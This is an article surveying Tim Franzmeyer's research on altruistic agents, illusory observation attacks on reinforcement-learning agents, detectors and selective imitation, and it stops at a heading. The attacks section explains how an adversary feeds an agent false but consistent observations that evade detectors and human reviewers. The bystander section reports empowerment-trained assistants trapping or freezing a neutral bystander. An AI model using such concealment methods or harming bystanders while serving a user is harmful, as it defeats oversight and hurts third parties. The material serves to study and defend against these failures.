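# Tim Franzmeyer's research on altruistic agents, illusory attacks and learning from human behaviour

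## Doctoral work at Oxford and agents that help without knowing the goal (2021–2022)

Tim Franzmeyer is a machine-learning researcher whose papers are about artificial agents that share a world with other agents or with people. He did most of this work as a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, with Philip Torr, João Henriques and Jakob Foerster. On his homepage, where the latest news item is from May 2025, he describes himself as a fourth-year PhD student interested in multi-agent systems, reinforcement learning, imitation learning, AI safety and large language models.

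Franzmeyer's papers move roughly from small simulations to language models. A paper on altruistic agents appeared in 2022 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and one on imitation between different domains followed at NeurIPS later that year. ICLR 2024 accepted two more, on illusory attacks and selective imitation, and ACL 2024 accepted a benchmark for language models. In June 2024 he began an internship at Meta AI in Seattle, on the team that handles safety in the later training stages of the Llama models. In November 2024 he moved to Google DeepMind in Zurich for an internship on reasoning in the Gemini models. The last entries in his news are two papers at ICML 2025 and a paper on hallucination that came out of the Meta internship.

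The early papers use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its rule for choosing them, usually a probability for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to make actions that led to high returns more probable.

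A Markov game is the usual model for several agents acting in one environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state based on the current state and all the agents' actions. Because no agent controls its future alone, one agent can help or hinder another.

One more notion is necessary. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ measures how spread out its distribution is:

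$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

### Options in place of a goal

The direct way to train one agent, the helper, to assist another, the leader, is to train the helper on the leader's reward. This requires someone to write that reward down, which is often hard when the leader is a person, because people's goals can be vague or contradict each other. The common alternative is to infer the goal from the leader's behaviour, but the helper may then efficiently pursue the wrong goal.

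In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) proposed that an agent could help another without knowing its goal, much as a person can hold a door open for a stranger without knowing where the stranger is going. They started from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to find the same intermediate things useful, such as resources, freedom of movement and open options. In AI safety this is normally a reason for worry, because it suggests that a capable system will seek power whatever its goal. The paper applies the idea to the agent being helped, called the leader. If most goals are easier to reach with more options, then a helper that widens the leader's options will probably serve the leader's goal, whatever it is.

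The argument depends heavily on the word "most", which later work revisited. But it at least makes helpfulness something a program can calculate, given a measure of how many options the leader has, and the paper offers three such measures.

Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader can reach $n$ steps from now. Every reachable state counts equally, even one the leader would almost never visit.

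Entropic choice replaces the count of reachable states with the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, $H(S^L_{t+n} \mid s_t)$, so states the leader is unlikely to reach add little. If $k$ states are reachable, the entropy is at most $\log_2 k$, and it equals $\log_2 k$ only when all of them are equally likely. Entropic choice is therefore a lower bound on the logarithm of discrete choice.

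Immediate choice measures choice only one step ahead. If every action leads to a different next state, the entropy of the next state equals the entropy of the leader's next action, $H(\pi_L(\cdot \mid s_t))$. Calculating this entropy takes little computation and no model of the environment, whereas the other two measures require an estimate of how the leader moves from state to state.

The helper then treats the chosen measure, $C_L$, as its own reward and maximises the discounted sum

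$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C_L(s_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. The sum matters because a helper may have to walk across a room, gaining nothing on the way, before it can open anything.

There is a trap in the entropic version. The state of a Markov game includes the helper as well as the leader, so a helper that simply maximised the entropy of future states could score well by wandering about at random. The joint state would become unpredictable even if the leader sat in a locked cell throughout. The paper's remedy is to condition on the helper's own actions $A_H$ over the same stretch of time:

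$$H(S_{t+n} \mid A_H, s_t) = H(S_{t+n}, A_H \mid s_t) - H(A_H \mid s_t).$$

The right-hand side follows from the chain rule for entropy. Its second term subtracts any unpredictability that the helper's own behaviour adds, so the reward includes only the unpredictability that remains once the helper's moves are known.

This is close to an older quantity, empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its later states, where mutual information is the amount that knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the states:

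$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S') = \max_{p(a)} \big[H(S') - H(S' \mid A)\big].$$

Choice keeps the first term and drops the second. The second term is zero in an environment without randomness, so dropping it hardly matters there, but it does matter in a noisy one. For example, a leader sliding at random on a sheet of ice may end up in any of twenty places, so its entropic choice is high, but its empowerment is low because its actions have little effect on where it ends up. Choice is simpler, though, because it depends only on the leader's states and does not require working out which action caused which state.

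### The grids, the apples and the game of tag

Franzmeyer and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2022. They ran their first tests in small grid worlds. In one, called Door, the helper learned to open a door, which let the leader into more of the grid. It learned this without being told that doors were good or that the leader wanted to go through.

The Dead End grid is more instructive because the helper could go wrong there. With a short horizon (a small $n$), it blocked the leader. This can easily happen because a leader in a narrow passage can reach only a few cells in two or three steps. The measure ignores whatever lies beyond the passage, so a helper with a short horizon can raise its score by keeping the leader out. A designer who does not know the leader's goal still has to know a fair amount about the leader, namely how far ahead its interests lie.

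The larger experiments used immediate choice. In level-based foraging, agents collect apples on a grid, and some apples have too high a level for a leader to pick without a cooperative partner. The helper performed nearly as well as a supervised agent trained explicitly to cooperate. In Tag, the leader has to escape pursuit, and three helpers share the space with it. These helpers outperformed the supervised baseline, although they had never received the leader's reward.

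A denser training signal may explain why helpers without the real objective did better than helpers with it. Tags are occasional, so a helper that learns only from them gets little information in between, while the entropy of the leader's next move changes at every step as the pursuer closes in. If so, the result shows that choice is a good training signal in a game where danger and lack of room go together, but it doesn't show that choice is generally a better objective than the leader's actual goal.

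Two features of these larger experiments limit what they show about helping people.

The first concerns the measure itself. Take an invented case, which is not in the paper. One leader stands before two open cells and is torn evenly between them; its immediate choice is 1 bit. Another stands before four open cells, goes to its favourite 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other three. Its immediate choice is

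$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{3} \approx 0.63 \text{ bits}.$$

The second leader has twice as many available moves but scores lower, only because it has a clear preference among them. Discrete choice would correctly rank the second leader higher. A helper trained on immediate choice can therefore earn reward from the leader's indecision as well as from its freedom, and may even lose reward by bringing the leader to a spot where the best move is obvious.

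The other limit is that, in foraging and in Tag, the program computed the helper's reward from the exact action probabilities in the leader's network, rather than estimating them from observed behaviour. That is legitimate in a simulation, and a trained helper no longer needs the reward to act. But the leader's policy was trained on the leader's goal, so some trace of the goal did reach the helper during training. A human leader's action probabilities can't be read directly, so someone would have to estimate them from behaviour, and the experiments don't show how well the method works when those estimates contain errors.

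### Assistance through empowerment

Later work on empowerment has taken up both limits. Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues (2024) took the first step in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They use a measure called effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's current action and a state some random number of steps later, under the policy the person actually follows rather than the best possible one. Their assistant learns to estimate this from experience, training one neural network to represent how likely future states are given the person's action and another to represent how likely they are without knowing the action. The difference between the two estimates measures the action's influence and serves as the assistant's reward. The assistant must observe the person's actions but doesn't need their probabilities, so it no longer has to read those from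 the leader's network.

They also supply a theorem where the altruism paper had an intuition. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for effective empowerment and $J$ for the person's average reward. For a long enough horizon,

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the better action. High empowerment thus guarantees a certain minimum of average reward. The requirement of a long horizon fits with the behaviour of the short-sighted helper in Dead End. The other assumptions are heavier. Every state must be reachable, and the person's possible goals must lie evenly spread over all states. $J$ is then an average over that whole spread, so the theorem is about "most goals" in quite a literal sense and promises nothing to a person with one particular goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer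 options for their holidays, and an assistant that protected their options would be working against them.

In experiments, the method did well on tasks where older methods failed. One of these was AvE, a 2020 method by Yuqing Du and colleagues, which scores a position by how spread out the person's end positions would be after random moves. On a grid where the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way, the two methods performed about equally with two blocks. With more blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random, while the new method did much better. In the cooking game Overcooked, in a layout where two cooks share a cramped room, the new method scored 91.3 and a random assistant 69.3. An assistant that tried to infer the person's reward inferred it poorly and scored 39.2, lower than the random assistant. In every experiment the "person" was a program, and the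 one in Overcooked had learned by copying recorded play.

Effective empowerment still counts indecision as freedom. In a deterministic world where each action leads to a different state, the one-step mutual information between action and next state equals the entropy of the action, so it is the same measure as immediate choice. The two hypothetical leaders would again score 1 bit and 0.63 bits.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) found a setting where this matters much less, by using the measure to identify where a person has little influence. Their assistant is a language model that suggests code while somebody programs. The influence of a programmer's next token on the later text can be no larger than that token's entropy, so the programmer has little influence to lose where the next token is predictable. The assistant should write those parts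 and hand over where the entropy rises, because indecision there is a useful sign that the programmer has a decision to make.

The procedure is short. Take a program from a dataset and cut it at a random point. Let a language model compute the probability of the text that really followed, token by token, and keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold $2^{-\eta}$. Then train the assistant to produce that continuation and no more. With $\eta = 0.32$, the setting for the simulated tests, the continuation has to be about 80% probable. With $\eta = 4$, the setting for the human study, 6% is enough. The method requires no ratings from users, only text. (The text in this case came from a language model's attempts at 4,138 competitive programming problems, which makes "what the human wrote" a slight fiction.)

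Eighteen programmers then compared the empowerment assistant with an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the empowerment assistant ($p = 0.015$). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. Its suggestions were also judged more relevant by 61%, but that result was compatible with chance. The empowerment assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. The study had no baseline that simply made fewer suggestions, so it cannot separate the benefit of stopping at the right moment from the benefit of interrupting less. In the simulated tests, which did include baselines with shorter suggestions,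 the empowerment assistant still had the highest share of problems solved. All of these tests used competitive programming problems, which are small and self-contained.

Still, the study used real people as leaders, and its results support the original idea. A third party poses the more serious problem.

### The bystander

In Franzmeyer's experiments, the only agent whose interests the help could harm is the pursuer in Tag, where a good helper is supposed to hem the pursuer in. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, use grid worlds with a user, whom the assistant serves, and a neutral bystander, whom it does not. Each scores a point for reaching their goal, and both can stand on the same goal square at once, so neither has to lose for the other to win. The assistant trains on one of four objectives that use no information about goals: empowerment, the AvE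 score, and the discrete choice and entropic choice measures from the altruism paper.

All four harmed the bystander in all four example grids. In one grid, the user started in a corner behind a box. The assistant freed the user by pushing the box into a hallway, which shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way without touching the box, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards. It did neither because its reward does not take the bystander into account. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did so more and more often during training.

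For these experiments, Yang and colleagues computed every objective as if the user moved at random. This removes the problem of indecision, since a user who picks evenly among four cells always scores 2 bits and one who picks evenly between two always scores 1. It also means that the assistant ignores which options the user cares about. The harm to the bystander therefore comes from the objective working as designed for one person in a space that two people need, not from the flaw in immediate choice.

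The researchers made 110 variants of one grid by moving the key and the goals, and empowerment hurt the bystander in 106 of them. These variants provide less independent evidence than 110 separate layouts would. The assistant's reward does not depend on where the goals are, so in most variants it faces nearly the same problem and finds nearly the same solution. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, where it prevented the assistant from pushing the box in. The walls and starting positions stayed fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect needs a bottleneck and that they designed the layouts by hand. A hospital corridor is also a bottleneck, however, and the experiments show that empowerment can hurt the bystander even when the two people's goals do not conflict.

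The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This worked better for the bystander than Yang and colleagues expected. In 52% of the 106 harmful layouts, the bystander ended up with more empowerment than at the start of training, and in the rest there was no significant change. But the user's reward dropped significantly. Adding the two empowerments also gives no principle for deciding how much of one person's to give up for the other's, and it requires the assistant to know what actions are available to every person who might walk past.

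## Attacks on an agent's observations that are hard to detect (2022–2024)

The altruism experiments assumed that the helpers saw their surroundings correctly. Franzmeyer next studied what happens when somebody tampers with what a trained agent observes. A first version of this work, *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, appeared as a workshop paper in 2022, and Franzmeyer and colleagues presented the finished work as a spotlight paper at ICLR 2024.

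*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary attacking a victim, which is an agent with a fixed policy trained in an environment without tampering. The adversary has access to the environment's true state and controls what the victim observes. It can't change the victim's actions directly, but false observations lead the victim to choose actions that suit a situation it isn't in.

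If the victim notices the manipulation, it can shut down or alert a human operator. The adversary doesn't know exactly how the victim would respond, so it tries to avoid detection. The attack also depends on the victim being unable to check its true reward during deployment, since that reward would often expose the deception. This is realistic for many robots, which receive no reward signal after training.

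### From small changes to plausible ones

Earlier attacks could change an agent's observations only by a limited amount. This limit came from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel an image. In reinforcement learning, a standard version is the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues, which the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats as a framework for studying robustness. The adversary may show the agent a false state within a set distance of the true one, and this distance is called the attack's budget.

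But an agent receives a sequence of observations, and even a small change can stand out in one. In CartPole, a simulated cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Under an SA-MDP attack, the cart seems to jump sideways between frames, which the simulation's physics doesn't allow. A large change can go unnoticed if the sequence makes sense. Burglars can play old footage to a security camera, and the Stuxnet malware did much the same to an industrial control panel. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limit how detectable the whole sequence is, rather than how far each observation is from the truth.

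### How much evidence an attack leaves

Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $P$ be the distribution of trajectories (sequences of observations and actions) under attack, and $Q$ the distribution in normal operation. Then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\log_2\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}.$$

For a single trajectory $\tau$, the logarithm is the evidence, in bits, that an attack is under way. The divergence averages this evidence over attacked episodes and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An illusory attack lowers the victim's return as far as possible while keeping the divergence at or below a limit $\varepsilon$.

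This limit constrains every possible test. Any test, however sophisticated, amounts to a list of trajectories that trigger an alarm. Its detection rate is the probability of that list under $P$, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of the same list under $Q$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds the gap between the two for any list at all:

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,\varepsilon}.$$

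When $\varepsilon = 0$, any detector raises an alarm as often in normal episodes as in attacked ones, so none can do better than chance. The guarantee also applies to detectors that nobody has built yet, which experiments could not test.

But this limit covers only one episode. Evidence from independent episodes adds up, so after $n$ of them the limit is $n\varepsilon$, and only an attack with zero divergence can continue indefinitely without becoming detectable. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best possible detector's edge is at most 0.06 after one episode, but the bound rises to 0.59 after a hundred.

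A one-step example shows how the need to stay hidden can limit the damage an adversary does. An episode starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. The victim makes one choice, which should depend on the state, and the episode ends. The right choice earns a reward of 2 in A and 1/2 in B, and a wrong choice earns nothing, so the expected return without an attack is 1. An adversary that always swaps the two states in the victim's observations reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The divergence is 1/3 of a bit. The best test on a single episode is to raise the alarm whenever A appears, which has a detection rate of 2/3 and a false-alarm rate of 1/3. The difference between these rates, 0.33, is just below the 0.34 that the inequality allows, and a longer run of episodes would make the swap obvious. The swap is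 detectable only because the two states have different probabilities. In an example that Franzmeyer and colleagues give, the two starting states are equally likely, so the victim can't detect a swap.

If the adversary always reports A as B but reports B as A only half the time, the victim sees A with probability $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$, the same as without an attack, so the divergence is zero. The victim chooses correctly only when it starts in B and sees B, which has probability 1/3, so its expected return is $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac16$.

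With those payoffs, this is also the most harmful attack with zero divergence. An adversary that misreports A with probability $p$ must misreport B with probability $p/2$ to preserve the observation frequencies. The victim's return is then $1 - \tfrac{5p}{6}$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. Complete concealment reduces the harm by only a sixth of a point. The calculation assumes that the victim keeps its policy. A victim that knew about this attack could do better, because an observation of A would always mean B. Franzmeyer and colleagues leave open what would happen if both sides adapted to each other.

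### Where perfect concealment is possible

The researchers call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack, and they built one for each of their four test environments by exploiting symmetries in the starting positions. In CartPole, the real pole falls over while the victim observes an episode that obeys the physics exactly and in which its moves keep the pole upright.

False observations do no harm in environments where a fixed sequence of moves always succeeds, because the victim can carry out the moves without looking. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, may be partly like this. Under the perfect attack it still earned 679 of its usual 958 points, and Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that its foot moves much the same way whatever it observes.

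Where zero divergence isn't possible, or would require the adversary to give up too much of the harm it could do, detection depends on what the victim can realistically check. The victim can check whether its observations are possible states of the environment, whether each observation follows from the previous one with the right probability, and whether anything earlier still has an influence that it shouldn't have. The last check is the hardest. For example, a process might normally end in state E or state F regardless of its route, while an altered version always ends in E if it passed through B and in F if it passed through C. Every single step can still occur with exactly the right frequency, so only a test that takes the route into account will reveal the change.

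Tests that check a long history of observations need a lot of data. In the paper's more practical attack, the researchers therefore try only to make each observation consistent with the one before it. They train this attack by reinforcement learning to reduce the victim's return.

### The tests in simulation

The four environments were CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Pendulum, the agent has to hold a pendulum upright, and in Hopper and HalfCheetah it moves a simulated body forward. The detector was a small neural network trained to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. It flagged an episode if a prediction was off by more than a threshold, which the researchers set so that 3% of normal episodes would cause a false alarm.

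The table gives the victim's average return, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. The SA-MDP attack and the learned illusory attack both had a budget of 0.2, relative to normalised observations.

| Environment | No attack | SA-MDP attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 (3.1%) | 9.3 (99.7%) | 9.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189.4 (3.2%) | −1,387.0 (97.7%) | −1,170.1 (4.9%) | −1,204.8 (3.6%) |
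| HalfCheetah | 2,594.6 (3.1%) | −1,643.8 (97.1%) | −178.9 (4.7%) | 5.9 (3.3%) |
| Hopper | 958.1 (3.4%) | −761.5 (95.6%) | −157.5 (3.5%) | 679.2 (3.2%) |

The detector caught the older attack almost every time but flagged illusory attacks hardly more often than normal episodes. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, the illusory attacks did less damage than the SA-MDP attack, but in CartPole the learned illusory attack did just as much.

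To measure harm and concealment together, Franzmeyer and colleagues scored an attack as zero in any episode that the detector flagged. On a scale where 100% is the greatest reduction in return, the SA-MDP attack averaged 87% before this adjustment and the learned illusory attack 67%. Multiplying these by the average share of unflagged episodes gives about 2% and 64%. The adjustment favours the defender because it assumes that an alarm always comes in time to prevent the harm. In CartPole, attacked episodes lasted only about nine steps, which leaves little time to respond to an alarm.

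The low detection rates should also be interpreted with caution, because the detector checked only whether each step was consistent with the last, which is what the attack aimed to ensure. The researchers also chose the limit on detectability with this detector in mind, so a stricter detector would have required a stricter limit and probably a weaker attack. The adversary had the environment's exact dynamics, while the defender had an approximation from a network with two hidden layers of ten units each. Because these environments are deterministic, a defender with the exact dynamics could in principle catch any step that departed from them, however slightly. The learned attack therefore depended on the detector's margin of error, but a better model of the environment would not expose the perfect attack.

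All this limits how far the detection rates apply elsewhere, but supports the paper's recommendation to build better detectors. An attack that a tiny network detects 97% of the time is a poor test of a system with any monitoring.

### Ten people and forty-two videos

The researchers also asked ten graduate students to judge short videos of CartPole and Pendulum, the two environments that people can follow without training. Participants watched a normal introduction video for each, then 42 clips, and marked each clip as showing the same system or a different one. They marked 81% of SA-MDP clips as different, compared with 34% of normal clips and 32% of clips with the learned illusory attack. The difference between the last two rates was not statistically significant.

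The paper concludes that participants could not tell illusory attacks from normal operation, but a study of ten people is too small to show that there is no difference. Even if every judgement is treated as independent, which overstates the evidence, the data are compatible with people flagging illusory clips about ten percentage points more often than normal ones. The published percentages fit nine people's answers better than ten, so one participant's answers may be missing. Participants also misjudged a third of the normal clips, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long. An operator who watches the same machine every day would have far more information to judge by. The study does show that people easily notice the older attacks, even when they don't know what to look for.

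### Training the victim to withstand attacks

A victim that can't detect an attack might still learn to cope with it. The paper tested two established methods for this. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every observation, so that a small planted change has less effect. Adversarial pretraining trains the victim alongside an adversary that attacks it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found that defences generally restored more of the victim's performance at an attack budget of 0.05 than at 0.2. At 0.2, smoothing reduced the harm from the learned illusory attack only from 67% to 59% of the maximum, and adversarial pretraining reduced it only to 65%. At 0.05, smoothing reduced the harm from the SA-MDP attack from 85% to 50%, but that from the learned illusory attack only from 55% to 47%. Smoothing increased the harm from an older attack, which looks for the smallest effective change, from 3%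 to 64%, perhaps because the added noise was itself a handicap. Pretraining against an SA-MDP adversary also increased the harm from the learned illusory attack at this budget, from 55% to 76%.

Even with the largest gains, the victim still performed poorly. In HalfCheetah, smoothing raised its return under the smaller SA-MDP attack from −1,571 to 101, still far below the normal return of 2,595.

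Later defences offer firmer guarantees against changes of limited size. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains an agent to widen the gap between the values it assigns to its best and second-best actions. The wider the gap, the larger the change in observation the agent can provably withstand without changing its choice. These guarantees do not cover perfect illusory attacks, which have no size limit and may show the victim a state far from the true one, where a different action would be best.

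*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives experimental evidence of the same weakness. Its attacks use a generative model to produce realistic false observations that change the content of the scene. The strongest defences tested also use a generative model, to clean up observations using the agent's recent history. These defences largely neutralised older attacks, but agents using them still lost substantial reward under the new ones, even when the adversary interfered at only a quarter of the steps.

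### Detectors with a longer memory

The obvious way to improve on the detector in the attacks paper is to have it use more than one step. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) took this up as part of a broader problem in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, a project that Franzmeyer co-supervised. Out-of-distribution detection means noticing that a deployed agent faces conditions unlike those of its training, whether or not an attacker caused them. The paper separates sensory anomalies, which change only what the agent observes (such as a smudge on a camera lens), from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment works (such as a change in gravity).

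Most earlier benchmarks used noise that was independent from one moment to the next, or a constant change such as different gravity. A smudge produces errors that persist, so Nasvytis and colleagues made each noise value depend on an earlier one:

$$Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-1} + \epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ sets how strongly the previous value carries over. In another version the noise depends on the value two steps back. The agents trained with uncorrelated noise. At a random point in each test episode the noise became correlated while its magnitude stayed the same, so a detector had to notice a new pattern, with no increase in noise to give it away.

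PEDM, the leading detector at the time, compares each observation with a learned one-step prediction, as the detector in the attacks paper does. The researchers scored detectors by the probability that an anomalous step gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. PEDM averaged 0.51 on plain noise series, 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment's true state. It did well only on a simulated robot arm called Reacher with noise that depended on the previous step, where it averaged 0.84.

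Their own detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics for each dimension of the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then measures how easily random splits of the data separate these statistics from those of normal examples, since unusual points take fewer splits to isolate. DEXTER scored best in 30 of the 32 new settings.

A second version adds up suspicion over time. If $A_t$ is the anomaly score at step $t$ and $\bar A$ is its average in normal operation, the running total is

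$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A),$$

and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes a threshold. Many slightly odd steps can then add up to an alarm, although none would be enough alone. On the plain noise series this version needed 20 to 28 steps on average. PEDM, with the same rule, had raised no alarm by the end of the 200-step episodes.

DEXTER isn't a general replacement, though. On older benchmarks with severe anomalies in CartPole, it scored between 0.55 and 0.71, while PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.0. It was close to chance in Reacher when the noise altered the arm's true state and depended on the previous step. It also examines each dimension separately, so it can miss a change in how two sensors' readings vary together. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both kinds of detector.

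The DEXTER paper cites illusory attacks as a reason to look for correlations over time, but it doesn't test the detector on any. A detector with a ten-step window might well catch the learned attack, which is trained only to make each step look consistent with the last. It couldn't distinguish a perfect attack from a normal episode, because every statistic that DEXTER computes would have the same distribution in both.

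Later work on detection includes *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, in which Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues sought guarantees for detectors by estimating the environment's transitions. *DEEDEE* (2025) replaced DEXTER's hundreds of features with two statistics, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a common benchmark for comparing such methods. *PolicyGuard* (2026) addresses a different threat, backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave. But its evaluation includes adversaries that know how the detector works, and a detector for illusory attacks would need to pass the same kind of test.

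### Sensors the adversary cannot reach

To defend against a perfect illusory attack, the victim needs information that the adversary does not control, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call reality feedback. In CartPole, they protected either the pole readings or the cart readings and let the adversary falsify the rest.

Protecting some of the victim's readings did almost nothing by itself. A victim with ordinary training averaged 9.8 points with the pole readings protected, compared with its normal 500, because it had never learned to rely on some readings more than others. A victim trained against an illusory adversary averaged 182 points with the pole readings protected, but only 16 with the cart readings protected. A designer therefore has to work out in advance which sensor matters most for the task, secure it, and train the agent under attack so that it learns to use that sensor. Even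 then, the victim recovered little more than a third of its normal score in one of the simplest of the four environments.

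## Imitating only the people who improve the group's result (2022–2024)

Franzmeyer also worked on agents that learn from recorded behaviour. Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, trained simulated robots on recordings of robots with different bodies. Their method selects the parts of the demonstrator's state, such as torso position, that best distinguish real movements from randomly paired states, and rewards the learner for reproducing them. Hopper and Walker travelled about half as far as they do when trained on their true rewards, and HalfCheetah about 13% as far. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, compared a diffusion model trained on expert behaviour with one trained on undirected or weaker behaviour. Diffusion models generate data by gradually removing noise. The researchers trained a network whose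 gradient matches the difference between the two models' outputs, so it can serve as a reward that steers the weaker model towards the expert. In simulated mazes, this reward peaked at the expert's true goal in 78% of cases.

In both papers, somebody had already separated the good demonstrations from the rest. Records of people acting in groups rarely come sorted. A traffic log may record the number of near misses at a junction in an hour but not which drivers caused them. *Select to Perfect* (2024), by Franzmeyer, Edith Elkind and colleagues, addresses this problem, as did an earlier workshop version, *Who to imitate*. The researchers assume access to a desired value function, which scores the outcome of a whole group's interaction but not the conduct of any one member.

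Plain behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy every recorded action, including those of careless drivers. Keeping only the high-scoring groups helps, but it also keeps poor members whose teammates made up for them and discards good members of low-scoring groups.

### Credit when the team must stay full

The standard way to divide a group's result among its members is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine the members arriving one at a time in random order, each receiving credit for the change in the score when they arrive. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the score of group $S$ and there are $n$ agents,

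$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This calculation requires scores for groups of every size. But a football team fields eleven players, so match records contain no results for a team of four, which would be playing a different game anyway. The records do contain results for teams in which one player has replaced another.

The Exchange Value uses these substitutions. For groups of a fixed size $m$,

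$$\mathrm{EV}_i=\mathbb{E}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big],$$

where $S$ is a random set of $m-1$ teammates and $j$ is a random agent who could fill the remaining place instead of $i$. If the records cover every possible group of that size, this is just the average score of the groups with $i$ minus the average score of the groups without.

Suppose that three agents work in pairs, and that AB scores 10, AC scores 6 and BC scores 4.

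| Agent | Average score with the agent | Score without the agent | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The values sum to zero because every substitution that favours one agent counts equally against another. A rule that keeps every group scoring above 5 would keep AB and AC, and so still copy C. Keeping only the agents with an Exchange Value above zero copies just A and B. Raising the group threshold to 8 would also exclude C, but it would keep only two of the six individual records (two per pair). Selecting by Exchange Value keeps four, including B's record from the worst pair.

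Where groups of every size exist, the Exchange Value has a linear relation to the Shapley value. Adding up an agent's Exchange Values for sizes 1 to $n-1$ gives $n\phi_i - v(N)$, where $N$ is the group of all agents and an empty group scores zero. The average over those sizes is therefore

$$\overline{\mathrm{EV}}_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\phi_i-\frac{v(N)}{n}\right).$$

An agent's average Exchange Value is positive exactly when its Shapley value exceeds an equal share of the total. The two measures rank agents identically, but only the Exchange Value can be used when all groups have the same size.

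Franzmeyer and colleagues then apply behaviour cloning only to agents whose Exchange Value is above a threshold $c$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{i:\,\mathrm{EV}_i>c}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

where $D_i$ holds the states that agent $i$ met and the actions it took. The policy learns to give high probability to what the selected agents did, and everybody else's actions drop out of the data. This requires neither a simulator nor a reward for individual actions.

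### Sparse and anonymous records

Real datasets contain only a few of the possible groups. If the records in the example covered only AB and AC, they would show that B is a better partner for A than C is, but there would be nothing to compare A with, because both groups include A.

Anonymous records are even harder to use, because if each person gets a new identifier in every episode, nobody appears in more than one group and teammates always receive the same Exchange Value. Ranking people by Exchange Value then amounts to ranking groups by score, the method it was meant to improve on.

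The researchers address this by treating similar agents as one agent and pooling their records. They can group agents by how they behave, or look for the grouping that makes the Exchange Values differ most. For the second method, suppose two good drivers each add 5 to any group's score and two bad ones each add 1. Separating the good drivers from the bad gives clusters with average contributions of 5 and 1, while pairing each good driver with a bad one gives two clusters that both average 3. Wrong groupings average out the differences between agents, so the grouping with the largest spread is likely to be the right one.

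With little data, though, this search can also pick out a cluster of people who were lucky to be in successful groups rather than skilled. When each person appears only once, scores alone can't separate teammates, so the grouping has to use their behaviour.

### Results in StarCraft and Overcooked

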